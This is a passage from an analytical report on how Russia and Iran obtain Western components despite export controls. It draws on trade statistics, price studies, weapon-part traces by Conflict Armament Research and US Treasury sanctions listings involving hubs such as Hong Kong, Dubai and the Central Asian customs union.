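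Both claims can be true, because weapons use only a small part of what the CHP codes cover. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, has described a newly built Kh-101 cruise missile that contained about 125 American components, in Ukrinform's *Russia receives about 60% of critical components for defense industry from China*. If each of 115 missiles a month needed that many, and Russia paid $100 per component, they would cost about $1.4 million a month, less than a tenth of the value of the integrated circuits that Hong Kong alone reports selling to Russia. Drones, radios, radars and the factories themselves need far more. Still, if Russia put its missile plants first, it could lose half of its chip imports and pass most of the shortage on to makers of cars and household appliances. Customs data would not show this shift, because the codes do not record which factory a chip went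 to.

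## Statistical studies of rerouting and prices

Import totals alone cannot show what export controls achieved, because the war changed demand at the same time. Suppose Russia imported $100 million of a certain chip annually both before and after the invasion, but its weapons factories needed $150 million after it. The controls may then have kept out a third of what Russia would otherwise have bought. Economists estimate this shortfall by comparing banned goods with similar goods that no government banned. Like their papers, this section calls goods "sanctioned" if the EU or another government banned its firms from selling them to Russia.

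### How difference-in-differences works

The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The figures in this invented example are EU exports in millions of dollars, before and after February 2022.

| EU exports | Before | After | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctioned goods to Armenia | 10 | 30 | ×3 |
| Other goods to Armenia | 10 | 20 | ×2 |
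| Sanctioned goods to the rest of the world | 1,000 | 1,200 | ×1.2 |
| Other goods to the rest of the world | 1,000 | 1,000 | ×1 |

Sanctioned exports to Armenia tripled, but other exports to Armenia doubled, perhaps because the Armenian economy was booming. Relative to other goods, sanctioned goods grew by a factor of 3 / 2 = 1.5. Some of that growth may come from a worldwide rise in demand for these products, since sanctioned goods also grew by a factor of 1.2 in trade with everyone else. Dividing by that factor gives 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, so sanctioned exports to Armenia ended up 25% higher than the other three rows would predict. This second comparison makes the method a triple difference.

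The 25% is much smaller than the growth in the raw figures. The model predicts that exports would have been $24 million without any rerouting of sanctioned goods, so it attributes only $6 million of the $20 million increase to sanctions. It also counts the doubling in exports of other goods as ordinary growth. If some of those goods went on to Russia too, for instance because their makers had voluntarily stopped selling there, the estimate is too low.

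The method assumes that the groups would have kept growing in parallel without the sanctions. Researchers check whether the groups grew in parallel before March 2022, and in the studies below they did. This check cannot rule out a wartime surge in demand for the banned products in particular, which would make the controls look less effective than they were.

### Trade through the Caucasus and Central Asia

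Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, studied EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia. They extended the work in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), using monthly EU and UK exports from January 2017 to December 2023. About 2,200 six-digit product codes were at least partly under EU sanctions. Exports of these goods to Russia fell 26% (luxury goods) to 89% (industrial goods) more than exports of other goods. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by an extra 25–45%. The new routes appeared within two to four months.

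The three countries then seem to have sent the goods on to Russia. Their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose to more than three times the level expected from their other exports.

Many of the goods may never have reached the three countries. Chupilkin and colleagues divided each country's recorded imports from the EU and UK by the exports the EU and UK recorded to that country. The ratio was close to one from 2017 to 2021, then fell by more than 40 percentage points in 2022 and further in 2023, leaving over $2 billion a year unaccounted for. For one type of engine part, it fell from 95% to 17%. The simplest explanation is that many trucks unloaded in Russia on the way. The gap was far smaller for neighbours outside the customs union, for which officers record goods as they leave the union. It did not widen for India, which the researchers used as a check because it trades heavily with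 both sides but has no land border with the union.

This trick saves the cost of shipping goods to Bishkek and back, and it probably accounts for 50–60% of the diverted trade. Relabelling banned goods as similar products that were legal to sell to Russia, such as declaring industrial X-ray machines as dental ones, seems to have mattered much less. Exports of these permitted products to the three neighbours rose only a little.

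Banks seem to have limited the extra exports to the three countries. Exporters of some goods usually ask for a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay once the exporter presents the right documents. Banks on both sides then check the customer. The extra exports were much smaller for these goods than for goods that firms normally sell without bank finance.

Exports of sanctioned goods from the EU, the UK and the US to the three countries rose by about $5 billion, less than 10% of the fall in direct EU and UK exports to Russia. This replacement rate varied widely by product. It exceeded half for more than 450 product codes and 100% for portable computers. The list also includes printers and porcelain tableware, so a high replacement rate does not show that a product matters to the military.

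### Following brands through Russian customs

Export statistics do not show what entered Russia, so several teams have used leaked Russian customs declarations. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, sorted these records by trademark. They classed a brand as Western if sellers in sanctioning countries had supplied more than half of Russia's imports of it in 2016–21. This lets them track an American phone that was made in China and never passed through the United States. Before the war, a trading company in Ireland supplied almost all of Russia's imports of one major US electronics brand. After March 2022, sellers in Hong Kong, the UAE, Turkey, China, Serbia and Uzbekistan took over, and imports of the brand returned to roughly their prewar level.

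The recovery was less complete for industrial goods and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) taken together. The figures compare March to December of each year and exclude trade within the customs union.

| Russian imports, $ billion | 2021 | 2023 | Change | Share of lost direct sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western brands, sold directly | 76.5 | 16.8 | −59.7 | |
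| Western brands, sold from neutral countries | 3.3 | 15.2 | +11.9 | 20% |
| Other brands | 49.6 | 65.4 | +15.8 | 26% |

Intermediaries replaced a fifth of the lost sales and other brands replaced another quarter, leaving $32 billion unreplaced. The split between the two is uncertain because goods with no recorded brand count as other brands. These goods make up about 35% of imports, and an importer of American chips has a reason to leave the brand field blank. However, Chupilkin and colleagues found no rise in missing brands in 2022.

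Of the Western-branded goods that arrived in Russia between March 2022 and December 2023, 23% by value came through a combination of product, brand and selling country that had never appeared before the invasion of Ukraine. These new combinations make it hard to stop the trade by watching known routes. They also suggest that a buyer who lost one supplier could usually find another, at least for popular brands.

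### Rerouting or substitution?

Researchers can also trace products by where they were made. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, matched bans by 35 countries, listed by date and ten-digit product code, to Russian customs records through 2023. Because governments banned different products, the researchers could compare, for example, a sanctioned product made in Germany with the same product made in a country that still allowed its export. Imports that a supplier's government had banned fell by 55% on average relative to other imports, and by 72% by the last quarter of 2023. A second version of the test, based on when each government acted, gave an average fall of 59%. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, used UN trade figures for 2019–2024 and also found a sharp and immediate fall in direct EU exports.

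Russia's imports of sanctioned products from ten friendly countries, including China, Turkey, Hong Kong and the UAE, rose by 138% relative to other trade. Customs records list both the country that shipped an item and the country that made it, so Egorov and colleagues could separate rerouting (a Turkish firm ships a German machine) from substitution (it ships a Turkish one). They found that rerouting accounted for almost all of the increase. Goods made in sanctioning countries made up about two thirds of it. Traders have reason to hide a Western origin, so the true share may be higher.

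This seems to contradict *Decision to leave*, where other brands replaced more of the lost trade than intermediaries did, and the KSE Institute's finding that most of Russia's CHP imports now come from producers outside the sanctions coalition. The methods explain at least part of the gap. *Decision to leave* adds up dollars, so a few very large flows, such as Chinese vehicles, can dominate its total. Egorov and colleagues estimate an average effect across thousands of products and remove any general growth in a country's sales to Russia. If China sold Russia more of everything, banned or not, their method would not count the increase as substitution. Both results can therefore be true, with hubs rerouting a wide range of products while Chinese makers took over some of the largest markets.

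Total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% relative to other products, while banned trade fell by 55%. Egorov and colleagues conclude from these figures that rerouting and substitution made up for about half of the loss. This estimate is rough because the 55% covers only imports from countries that had banned a product, while the 27% covers imports of the product from all countries. By their count, banned trade was 36% of Russia's pre-war imports, and products that at least one country had banned were a little over 80%. Banned trade was therefore about 45% of imports of the affected products, and a 55% fall in it would lower the total by only about 25% even if nothing replaced it. The two averages probably give small and large products similar weight, so they cannot be combined in this way, and "about half" should not be read as a share of dollars.

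The estimated effect also depends on modelling choices. An August 2025 draft of the same paper put the fall in banned imports at 62%, and the November version put it at 55%.

The researchers then examined whether firms inside Russia had lost revenue. Firms that had imported soon-to-be-banned goods before the war lost 14% of their revenue relative to other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Suppliers to the military also lost revenue. If unrecorded smuggling had filled the gap in the customs data, these firms should have done better. The revenue figures stop in 2023, and they cannot show whether the state protected a few important missile plants while the average supplier lost revenue.

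*Escaping Protectionism*, by Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, also finds substantial imports of goods from sanctioning countries that arrived through hubs, but it puts the records into a model of world trade in which prices and routes adjust everywhere at once. The model separates legal diversion, such as a buyer's switch to a Chinese maker, from illegal re-exports. It can compare actual enforcement with two hypothetical cases, one with perfect enforcement, where no goods are re-exported, and one where nothing hinders re-exports. A difference-in-differences study cannot make that comparison because no data exist from a world with perfect enforcement. The model's results depend on how well it describes buyers' and sellers' responses to prices.

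### What Russian buyers paid

Customs records rarely give a price, so researchers divide a shipment's value by its weight or number of items to get a unit value. They then compare what Russia paid with what other buyers paid under the same product code.

In *From sanctions to price surges*, a study from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Korhonen and Simola (2025) compared sanctioned goods with other goods before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then looked separately at China and Turkey. Unit values of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. The gap between sanctioned and other products was 40% overall, according to Fortune (2025), and Turkish exporters charged Russia 25–55% more. In the BOFIT study, the unit price of Chinese ball bearings doubled and the price of tapered roller bearings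 nearly quadrupled.

*Working Around Sanctions*, a CEPII study by Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), compared prices for the same product from the same country across destinations. Prices at Russia's border rose by 13% on average relative to prices elsewhere, and by 122% for CHP items from countries that had not imposed sanctions.

The CEPII study attributes the general rise mainly to exporters' higher profit margins, with about 3% from freight and insurance. For CHP items, however, it estimates that the price exporters declared rose by about 45%, and that the ratio of the price declared on arrival in Russia to the exporters' price rose by 53%. Together these produce the 122% increase (1.45 × 1.53 = 2.22). Freight is a small part of the cost of microchips, so transport and insurance alone seem unlikely to explain the 53% rise. Some of it may be the profit of middlemen who bought the goods after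 they left port, or the result of exporters declaring less than they received.

*Lost in transit* finds that unit values of EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by only about 3% relative to other destinations, while unit values of those countries' exports to Russia rose by around 70%. The goods in the two flows may differ, so the gap is an imprecise measure of profit. But it suggests that buyers in the hubs paid close to the normal price and that most of the premium was added on the onward sale to Russia.

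*Decision to leave* found that Western-branded goods became 20–25% more expensive relative to other brands of the same product. The increase was about 6% for companies that largely continued operating in Russia and 34% for companies that announced a complete withdrawal. A supplier that refuses to sell can therefore raise the buyer's costs even when it cannot keep its products out of the country.

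The largest estimate comes from the KSE Institute's July 2026 tracker, in which Risinger and colleagues calculate that Russia paid about 300% more for Chinese CHP items in 2025 than China's other customers did, or four times as much. They also find that Russia's premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. The two figures use different benchmarks. For example, a Chinese part might sell for $4 in Russia and $1 elsewhere, while buyers around the world pay an average of $3 for parts of that type from all makers. Russia would then pay 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price.

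The premium on Chinese goods is high for machine tools and lowest for integrated circuits and radio equipment, the top two tiers of the CHP list. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, which may be because the goods were better or more specialised. Risinger and colleagues make no claim about what caused the later rise, and they stress that choices about outliers, units and averages heavily affect the results.

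### From price to quantity

If the value of imports stays at $100 million while the price of a component rises from $10 to $12.50, the buyer gets 8 million components instead of 10 million. In general, the new quantity is the old quantity times the ratio of new to old import value, divided by one plus the fractional price rise.

| Comparison | Extra paid | Quantity per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
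| All goods, Russia against other buyers (Emlinger and Lefebvre) | 13% | 88% |
| Western brands against other brands (*Decision to leave*) | 20–25% | 80–83% |
| Sanctioned goods from Turkey (Korhonen and Simola) | 25–55% | 65–80% |
| CHP items from countries without sanctions (Emlinger and Lefebvre) | 122% | 45% |
| Chinese CHP items, 2025 (Risinger and colleagues) | about 300% | 25% |

How effective the controls appear depends on which row's price increase is used. Bilousova and colleagues found that the value of Russia's CHP imports fell by 10% in 2023. If prices had risen by 25%, Russia would have received 28% fewer items, and if they had risen by 122%, it would have received 60% fewer.

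The smaller rise is probably more accurate for Russia's whole basket of imports, because buyers also moved to cheaper countries. Before the war, goods from sanctioning countries cost 78% more on average than the same products from elsewhere, according to Emlinger and Lefebvre. If a German part cost $178 and a Chinese equivalent $100, and the Chinese seller then raised the price by 122%, the Russian buyer would pay $222. That is 25% more than the German part used to cost, for a part that may be worse. This example is only illustrative, because the 78% is an average for all goods, not for CHP items.

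### How far the measurements can be trusted

A unit value is an average over everything in a shipment or product code, so it can change even when no price does. If a code covers plain bearings at $1 and precision bearings at $6, a country that buys 80 plain and 20 precision bearings pays an average of $2 each. If it switches to 40 plain and 60 precision, the average rises to $4. A factory that switched from making cars to making missiles might change its orders this way, and the increase would look like a 100% markup.

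A shift to lower-quality goods reduces unit values and can hide a markup. Egorov and colleagues found no relative rise in the unit values of sanctioned products, measured by weight, and suggest that Russian buyers may have moved to cheaper versions. EconPol (2024), a European network of economic researchers, also concluded from values and quantities that Russia had shifted towards lower-quality suppliers. A buyer who pays the same price for a worse part is worse off, but a price comparison doesn't show this loss. The evidence for a markup is stronger where several methods agree, as they do for CHP items from countries that have not sanctioned Russia.

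Product codes also cover more goods than the bans do. The EU restricted champagne but not prosecco, and both fall under one six-digit code for sparkling wine. Researchers usually treat the whole code as sanctioned, so they count some legal trade as evasion and underestimate the fall in banned trade.

The studies based on individual customs declarations end in 2023, before the records deteriorated, and they omit most trade inside the customs union. Egorov and colleagues repeated their main test with partner countries' export figures, which include that trade, and found an even larger fall in sanctioned products. The missing trade therefore probably did not produce their result for 2022–23. No comparable study covers later years, when the routes and their costs may have changed substantially.

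Adding up figures for different hubs can also count the same chip more than once. A chip that goes from Germany to Hong Kong, then to Kyrgyzstan and then to Russia appears in three countries' export statistics. The sum of Hong Kong's extra sales to Kyrgyzstan and Kyrgyzstan's extra sales to Russia includes it twice. Russian import declarations avoid this because the chip enters Russia only once.

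### How much of the lost trade came back

| Study | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Lost in transit* | Extra exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, as a share of lost direct exports | Under 10% |
| *Decision to leave* | Western brands sold from neutral countries, as a share of lost direct sales | 20% |
| *Decision to leave* | The same, plus growth in other brands | 46% |
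| Egorov and colleagues | Average offset across products, all sources | About half |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Products whose lost volume other suppliers fully replaced | 37% of sanctioned products, 73% of CHP items |
| Bilousova and colleagues | Value of CHP imports in 2023 compared with before the controls | 90% |

The lowest figure covers three small economies and leaves out China, Turkey, Hong Kong and the UAE, which handled far more. *Decision to leave* covers those hubs but not the customs union, so the true share that came through intermediaries is probably above 20%. Adding the two figures gives an upper limit of about 30%, which may be too high because a truck that unloaded in Russia on its way to Kazakhstan could appear in both sets of records.

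The last two rows cover weapon components, for which demand was stronger. They also don't account for what Russia would have bought without the controls. In *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) also found imports of battlefield goods close to their pre-invasion level. During a war, a return to that level could still leave factories short.

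The 73% is a share of product codes, so a code worth a few million dollars counts as much as the one for processors. Bearings and navigation equipment recovered, while integrated circuits, which are worth much more and weigh very little, have been among the hardest products to replace. That is probably why most CHP codes could recover in volume even though the controls reduced Russia's supply of the parts it wanted most.

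## Weapon parts, company records and sanctions listings

Trade statistics don't track goods after they cross the border. Investigators can trace a part from a downed weapon back through sales records to the point where the part left lawful trade. They can also start with a trading company and look up its owners, customers and suppliers. These methods cover far fewer goods than trade statistics, but they can identify the seller, the route and sometimes the weapon.

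### How investigators trace a part

*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) describes the methods and results of Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones and co-wrote the study. CAR's teams photograph a weapon and its components and record the markings on each part, which usually include the maker's logo, a part number and a date code. Many makers print the date as four digits for the year and week, so 2302 means the second week of 2023.

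CAR then sends the maker a trace request, asking who bought parts from that batch. The maker often names a distributor, which may then name a customer. The trace ends when a company does not reply or has no record of where the part went. CAR sent more than 1,500 trace requests between February 2022 and April 2025.

In 2024, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined North Korean ballistic missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine and found two components from the same European company. The company had lawfully exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, which reported three Chinese wholesalers as its customers. One wholesaler had taken part in trade shows for Chinese and North Korean firms since at least 2009. CAR did not trace the components from the wholesalers to the missile factory.

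Makers rarely put serial numbers on small parts, so a trace often leads to a batch rather than a single sale. If a maker sold one batch to four distributors, any of them could have supplied the part. CAR narrows the possibilities by comparing many traces. Hundreds of supply chains for parts from different makers led back to a handful of large distributors.

A date code shows the earliest a part could have left the factory. A European chip made in 2024 and found in a Russian drone must have got around controls that already existed. A chip from 2019 is much weaker evidence, because the weapons factory may have bought it before the war, or a broker may have sold it from old stock last year. CAR traced one Japanese part in a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, to a batch the maker sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017. UN investigators had found parts from the same batch in drones that Yemen's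 Houthis used against Saudi Arabia in 2019.

### What the wreckage contains

Since the invasion, CAR has documented well over 12,000 parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine. The parts were made by about 300 companies, 56 of them headquartered in the US. US-owned brands account for a third of the parts in Russian missiles and drones and 48% of those in Iranian drones.

Shkurenko finds that US companies account for about 68% of the roughly 5,800 entries in the Ukrainian military intelligence service's database of foreign parts, with Analog Devices and Texas Instruments at the top. That is about twice CAR's figure for Russian weapons, but CAR's total includes Russian parts. In a CAR sample of 3,211 parts, about 53% of those from missiles and 68% of those from drones were foreign. If US companies accounted for a third of all parts, they would account for roughly 50% to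 63% of the foreign ones, much closer to the Ukrainian result. Neither figure shows where the parts were made, and makers have told CAR that some are counterfeits.

Russian missiles depend on foreign parts much less than the drones do. CAR examined a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered in August 2024, a few months after Russia built it. Russian companies had made almost half of the 466 parts that CAR could date. They made 29% of the parts from 2021 but 90% of those from 2023. By these figures, only about two dozen of the foreign parts were made in 2023. The factory seems to have combined older foreign stock with new Russian parts, which fits the fall in Russia's chip imports. But this was one missile, and other models may differ.

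The drones show little sign of such a switch. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) identified the brand of more than 1,400 parts from 20 Shahed-type drones that it documented between 2022 and 2024, and all but 15 of those parts were foreign. CAR did find that an Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, made two types of component in these drones. The company was on no UN, EU or US sanctions list when CAR named it in July 2023.

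The mix of foreign suppliers has changed, however. The US share of the parts in Shaheds fell from 82% in 2022 to 57% in 2024, according to CAR figures in StateWatch's *Iranian Shaheds* (2025). This does not prove that American parts became scarce, because their share would also fall if a factory added Chinese parts. The Insider's *A shot from Captain Morgan* found that Russia bought many essential parts, including engines and carbon fibre, directly from large Chinese companies. Some documents described the goods as snowmobile parts, and at least one supplier was registered to college students.

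More recent wrecks contain many parts that date from after the controls began. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* draws on Ukrainian intelligence files on two Geran-2 drones (the Russian version of the Shahed) from 2025. One, from the Alabuga plant, had 294 foreign parts, including German transistors from 2023 and 2024. The other, from the Kupol plant, had 112, including an Austrian sensor from 2024. Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components* describes a similar count by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, which identified hundreds of parts in these drones and traced only a few dozen to Russian makers.

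The parts can also reach the front quickly. An Iranian Shahed drone that Ukrainian forces recovered in April 2023 contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made about three months earlier, in the second week of January. The converter did not have to evade Western controls, so this case is better evidence of how fast Iran's factories work than of how fast a hub can deliver a restricted chip.

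Russia was building about 3,000 Geran-2 drones a month by the end of 2025, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures. If the two dismantled drones were typical, the factories needed about 340,000 to 880,000 foreign parts a month. This estimate helps show the total quantity of parts, but not how many came through a hub. Bosch, for example, told reporters that it had made and sold in China a spark plug found in the Kupol drone. The plug reached Russia inside a Chinese engine.

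Wreckage is evidence only of purchases that succeeded, not of shipments that customs officers seized or payments that banks blocked. Even a complete inventory of every Geran-2 would not show what share of their orders buyers lost or how much they paid. CAR also sees only some of the recovered weapons, many of them badly damaged, so its figures are not a random sample.

### What manufacturers say

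CAR found no evidence that manufacturers had known about the military use of these parts or had sold them directly to Iran, to North Korea or, since the invasion, to Russia. Many replied that the parts needed no export licence at the time of sale.

In January 2025, a European company said it could not trace a relay that had ended up in a North Korean missile because the part has many civilian uses, is mass-produced without serial numbers and is sold through several distributors. The company said it could not see or control what happened after that, including resale online.

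This defence is convenient for manufacturers, but it is plausible for a cheap part sold in huge numbers. It is a less convincing reason to do nothing, because CAR's traces keep leading to the same few distributors. Some manufacturers can also follow a part beyond the first sale. The Austrian company ams-OSRAM told reporters that its sensor had gone to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024 and then to a Chinese company, which ams-OSRAM considered the end user. The contract prohibited military use.

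Leaked customs records list no imports of the manufacturer's products after early 2024, so the Kyiv Independent thinks the sensor probably reached Russia inside a Chinese servo drive. Missing records are weak evidence because the Russian data now have so many gaps, but Ukrainian intelligence found the sensor inside a servo drive, which supports this explanation.

The German chipmaker Infineon has a "No Russia" clause in its distribution agreements, and every delivery note repeats the ban. More than 20 Russian trading companies still imported its products in 2024 from wholesalers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey. Wholesalers who buy from other wholesalers have not signed an agreement with Infineon.

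Buyers inside Russia may not need to contact a hub. Reporters from the Kyiv Independent tried to order American and European chips there on behalf of a Russian arms manufacturer and received numerous offers. Their test is the most direct evidence cited here that these chips are easy to find, although it doesn't show that the sellers would have delivered, and the reporters give no prices or waiting times.

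### Iran's procurement through Dubai

Iran was buying restricted technology through Dubai long before Russia did. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a network from a base of trading companies in Dubai that sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the ship *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts, and the network had sent them through Dubai.

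Dubai has a large Iranian merchant community and a great deal of lawful trade with Iran. When the US tightened its sanctions in 2012, people in Dubai persuaded their partners in Abu Dhabi, the federal capital, to let the trade continue because it benefited the economy, according to Mehran Haghirian, a researcher at the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation, in eNCA's *Iran's economic ties to Dubai hard to break despite war* (2026). In 2024 the UAE supplied 30.6% of Iran's imports, worth about $21 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *What's behind the UAE's decision to cut Iran trade ties?* (2026). Most of these goods were re-exports, ranging from phones to meat, and a few boxes of small motors would be easy to hide among them.

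The UAE also handles payments for goods that go elsewhere. Hayes describes leaked emails about deals for drone parts and metals between the Alabuga drone plant and Sahara Thunder, a front company for Iran's defence ministry. The Russians paid partly in gold through a company in the UAE, and the parts crossed the Caspian Sea on ships that switched off their tracking equipment.

UN restrictions on missile and drone technology for Iran expired in October 2023. If the disputed return of UN sanctions on 27 September 2025 is valid, the UAE and Turkey must apply them regardless of their position on US sanctions.

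### One Iranian network from order to delivery

In the best-documented case, the buyer was Pishgam Electronic Safeh Company (PESC), an Iranian firm that supplies the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force. It wanted servomotors, the small motors that move a drone's control surfaces. The table follows the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Transnational Procurement Network Supporting Iran's One-Way Attack UAV Program*, which announced sanctions on the network in September 2023.

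| Step | Company | Place | Alleged role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | PESC | Iran | Bought thousands of servomotors for the Guards |
| Sale | Hongkong Himark | Hong Kong | Filled several orders worth over $1 million; an official falsified invoices to hide the Iranian user |
| Payment | Dal Enerji and Anka Port | Turkey | Handled hundreds of thousands of dollars in payments to Himark |
| Shipping | Farhad Ghaedi Goods Wholesalers | Dubai | Arranged shipment of thousands of servomotors through Dubai to PESC |

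One of the motors then turned up in Ukraine, in the remains of a Shahed that Russia had launched. This case is stronger than most listings because the motor links the alleged purchases to an actual weapon.

The division of labour protected the network. A bank in Turkey handled a Turkish company's payment to a Hong Kong supplier, with no Iranian name on either side. Customs in Dubai could see a consignment for a local wholesaler. Himark's official knew who the real buyer was, according to the Treasury, but the invoices did not name the buyer.

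Later listings add people who worked for PESC. The US Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV Procurement Networks*, from April 2026, names a Tehran money changer who paid suppliers from bank accounts in third countries. It also names an associate of PESC's chief executive whose Dubai address received shipments, and an agent who handled receipt and delivery. A month later, the Treasury's *Economic Fury Disrupts Networks Supplying Weapons and UAV Components to Iran* added a company in Ningbo, China, that had supplied or tried to supply PESC with millions of dollars' worth of carbon fibre and other materials. An earlier Treasury listing named an Indonesian hobby shop that had helped ship at least 100 servomotors meant for PESC.

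These additions suggest that PESC kept buying after 2023, but the Treasury gives no dates for the deals, so some may be older ones that it discovered later.

### Treasury listings in 2025 and 2026

The US has stepped up its listings since UN sanctions returned. In November 2025 it listed 32 people and entities in Iran, the UAE, Turkey, China, Hong Kong, India, Germany and Ukraine, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Disrupts Iran's Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* (2025). In an accompanying statement, republished by the website Iran Watch (2025), the US presented the listings as support for the renewed UN measures. By May 2026 the Treasury had announced six such rounds.

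Turkish companies appear mainly as suppliers of materials and payers. In the April 2026 round, the US Treasury listed a textile firm that had made hundreds of shipments of cotton linters, short fibres that factories can turn into an ingredient of rocket propellant. Cotton linters also have civilian uses, so a customs officer would have had little reason to stop them. In February, the Treasury had named nine people and entities in Iran, Turkey and the UAE for helping to procure chemicals and machinery for weapons or supplying drones to other countries.

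In the May round, the Treasury described an attempt to buy shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missiles from China. It said a Dubai company handled the payment, transferring millions of dollars to a company in Hong Kong, while another Hong Kong firm and one in Belarus acted as intermediaries to hide the Iranian buyer.

In a further round in June, the US Treasury listed people and companies in China and Hong Kong, and in August it acted against a scheme to buy equipment for missile development and nuclear research. *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) reports listings in late September that included targets in Russia, China, Hong Kong and Pakistan. In early November, the US was still trying to stop the supply of portable anti-aircraft weapons, according to *US issues sanctions over efforts to supply Iran with portable air-defence weapons* (The National,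 2026).

A sanctions listing is an official allegation that the Treasury does not have to prove in court first. Its announcements summarise transactions without publishing the invoices or bank records behind them, and the summaries can be hard to reconcile. In its 2023 announcement, for example, the Treasury put PESC's servomotor purchases at hundreds of thousands of dollars but said that Himark alone filled orders worth more than $1 million. A listed company can ask the Treasury to remove it, but few people outside the government can check which side is right.

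The Treasury can list a company for having "provided, or attempted to provide" support, and it often does not say which. A listing may therefore not show whether the goods arrived, which readers need to know to judge how reliable a route is.

The number of listings is also a poor measure of a hub's importance. The Washington Institute's *Shutting Iran's Emirati Back Door to Banks and Supply Chains* counts 353 UAE-linked entities under US sanctions related to Iran, second only to China's 469. The Treasury sanctioned at least 154 UAE-based entities in the year to August 2026. These totals include banks and oil traders as well as buyers of weapon parts, and they grow when the US assigns more investigators or wants to put pressure on a government. A hub with few listings may have little illicit trade or may just have attracted little attention.

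### The Gulf route after the war of 2026

The war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 disrupted the Dubai route more than years of listings had. Iran attacked the UAE, and most trade between them stopped. Rising (2026), in *United Arab Emirates suspends trade with Iran*, reports that some shipping resumed in late June, but that the UAE suspended all trade with Iran on 19 August after new missile fire. These disruptions put every order that depended on lawful shipping from Dubai at risk, even if the buyer had disguised it well.

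Some trade has continued. In September two wholesalers told AFP that they still brought goods from Iran to Dubai, notably through ports in Oman, but one said that exports from the Emirates were no longer possible. Iran's procurement agents need those exports, so the suspension appears to have affected them somewhat too. Flights between Iran and Dubai had also resumed, and servomotors and chips are small enough to carry in luggage. No public case shows that anyone has used the flights for this since August.

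The suspension may have less effect on payments. Max Meizlish, a former US sanctions official, says shell companies based in China and Hong Kong move billions of dollars from Iran's oil sales through the UAE. Because these companies are not Iranian on paper, a ban on direct dealings with Iran may not cover them. An Iranian buyer could still use that money to pay a supplier in Shenzhen and have the goods shipped by a route that avoids the Gulf.

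It is unclear how long the change will last. The Washington Institute thinks the UAE is ready to cut financial ties that survived all earlier pressure. Haghirian thinks the suspension is partly meant to push Iran back to negotiations, and doubts that it will end informal trade. The Dubai branches of Iran's Bank Melli were still receiving customers in September, after years under US sanctions.

### Hong Kong's policy

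Hong Kong appears in nearly every kind of evidence here, as the place where distributors sold chips, front companies placed orders or intermediaries received money. Its government enforces only UN sanctions. In October 2022, when reporters asked about a sanctioned Russian oligarch's yacht in the harbour, Chief Executive John Lee said sanctions by individual governments had no legal basis in the city.

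StateWatch, a think tank in Kyiv, explains in *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025) that Hong Kong enforces even UN sanctions only when China's foreign ministry tells it to. China disputes the return of UN sanctions on Iran, so Hong Kong is unlikely to enforce them. StateWatch, which draws on a 2024 study by the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, adds that the city does not fully enforce UN sanctions on North Korea, even though Beijing has told it to.

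Hayes found no evidence in CAR's cases that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew about the sales or took part in them. But a seller who breaks no Hong Kong law faces little risk from the local police, and the main risks come from foreign suppliers and banks.

### Hong Kong's supplier companies

StateWatch used leaked Russian customs records to study 55 Hong Kong companies that supplied Russia with Western-made CHP items (counting Taiwan as Western) between January 2024 and February 2025. The goods were worth at least $55 million, about $4 million a month. This is far less than Hong Kong reports selling to Russia, partly because StateWatch left out Chinese-made goods and partly because the customs records are incomplete.

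BK SMKs New Material Technology accounted for more than a third of the total. It supplied over $20 million of Mellanox network equipment through a logistics firm in the UAE that was already under sanctions, though BK SMKs itself was not. Taiwanese goods made up 54.4% of the value of all sales. Other goods included American chips, Japanese bearings and machine tools, and Czech test equipment.

According to company records, Russians founded 8 of the 55 firms, and people from Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Estonia and India founded another 5. Some firms have share capital of only 1 to 100 Hong Kong dollars, and several share an address with other suppliers. StateWatch says neither sign proves a connection on its own, but considers the two together evidence of a shell company. Many small, honest Hong Kong traders also use a shared address, and StateWatch does not say how common these features are among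 them.

Some of the suppliers handle non-Western goods. StateWatch cites Ukrainian intelligence records that link three Hong Kong companies to Chinese jet engines, temperature sensors and related parts in the Banderol, a cruise missile that Russia first used in 2025. Western export controls would do little to stop a Hong Kong trader from selling a Chinese engine to Russia. A sanctions listing is one of the few tools that the US and EU have against such sales.

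### Replacing a listed company

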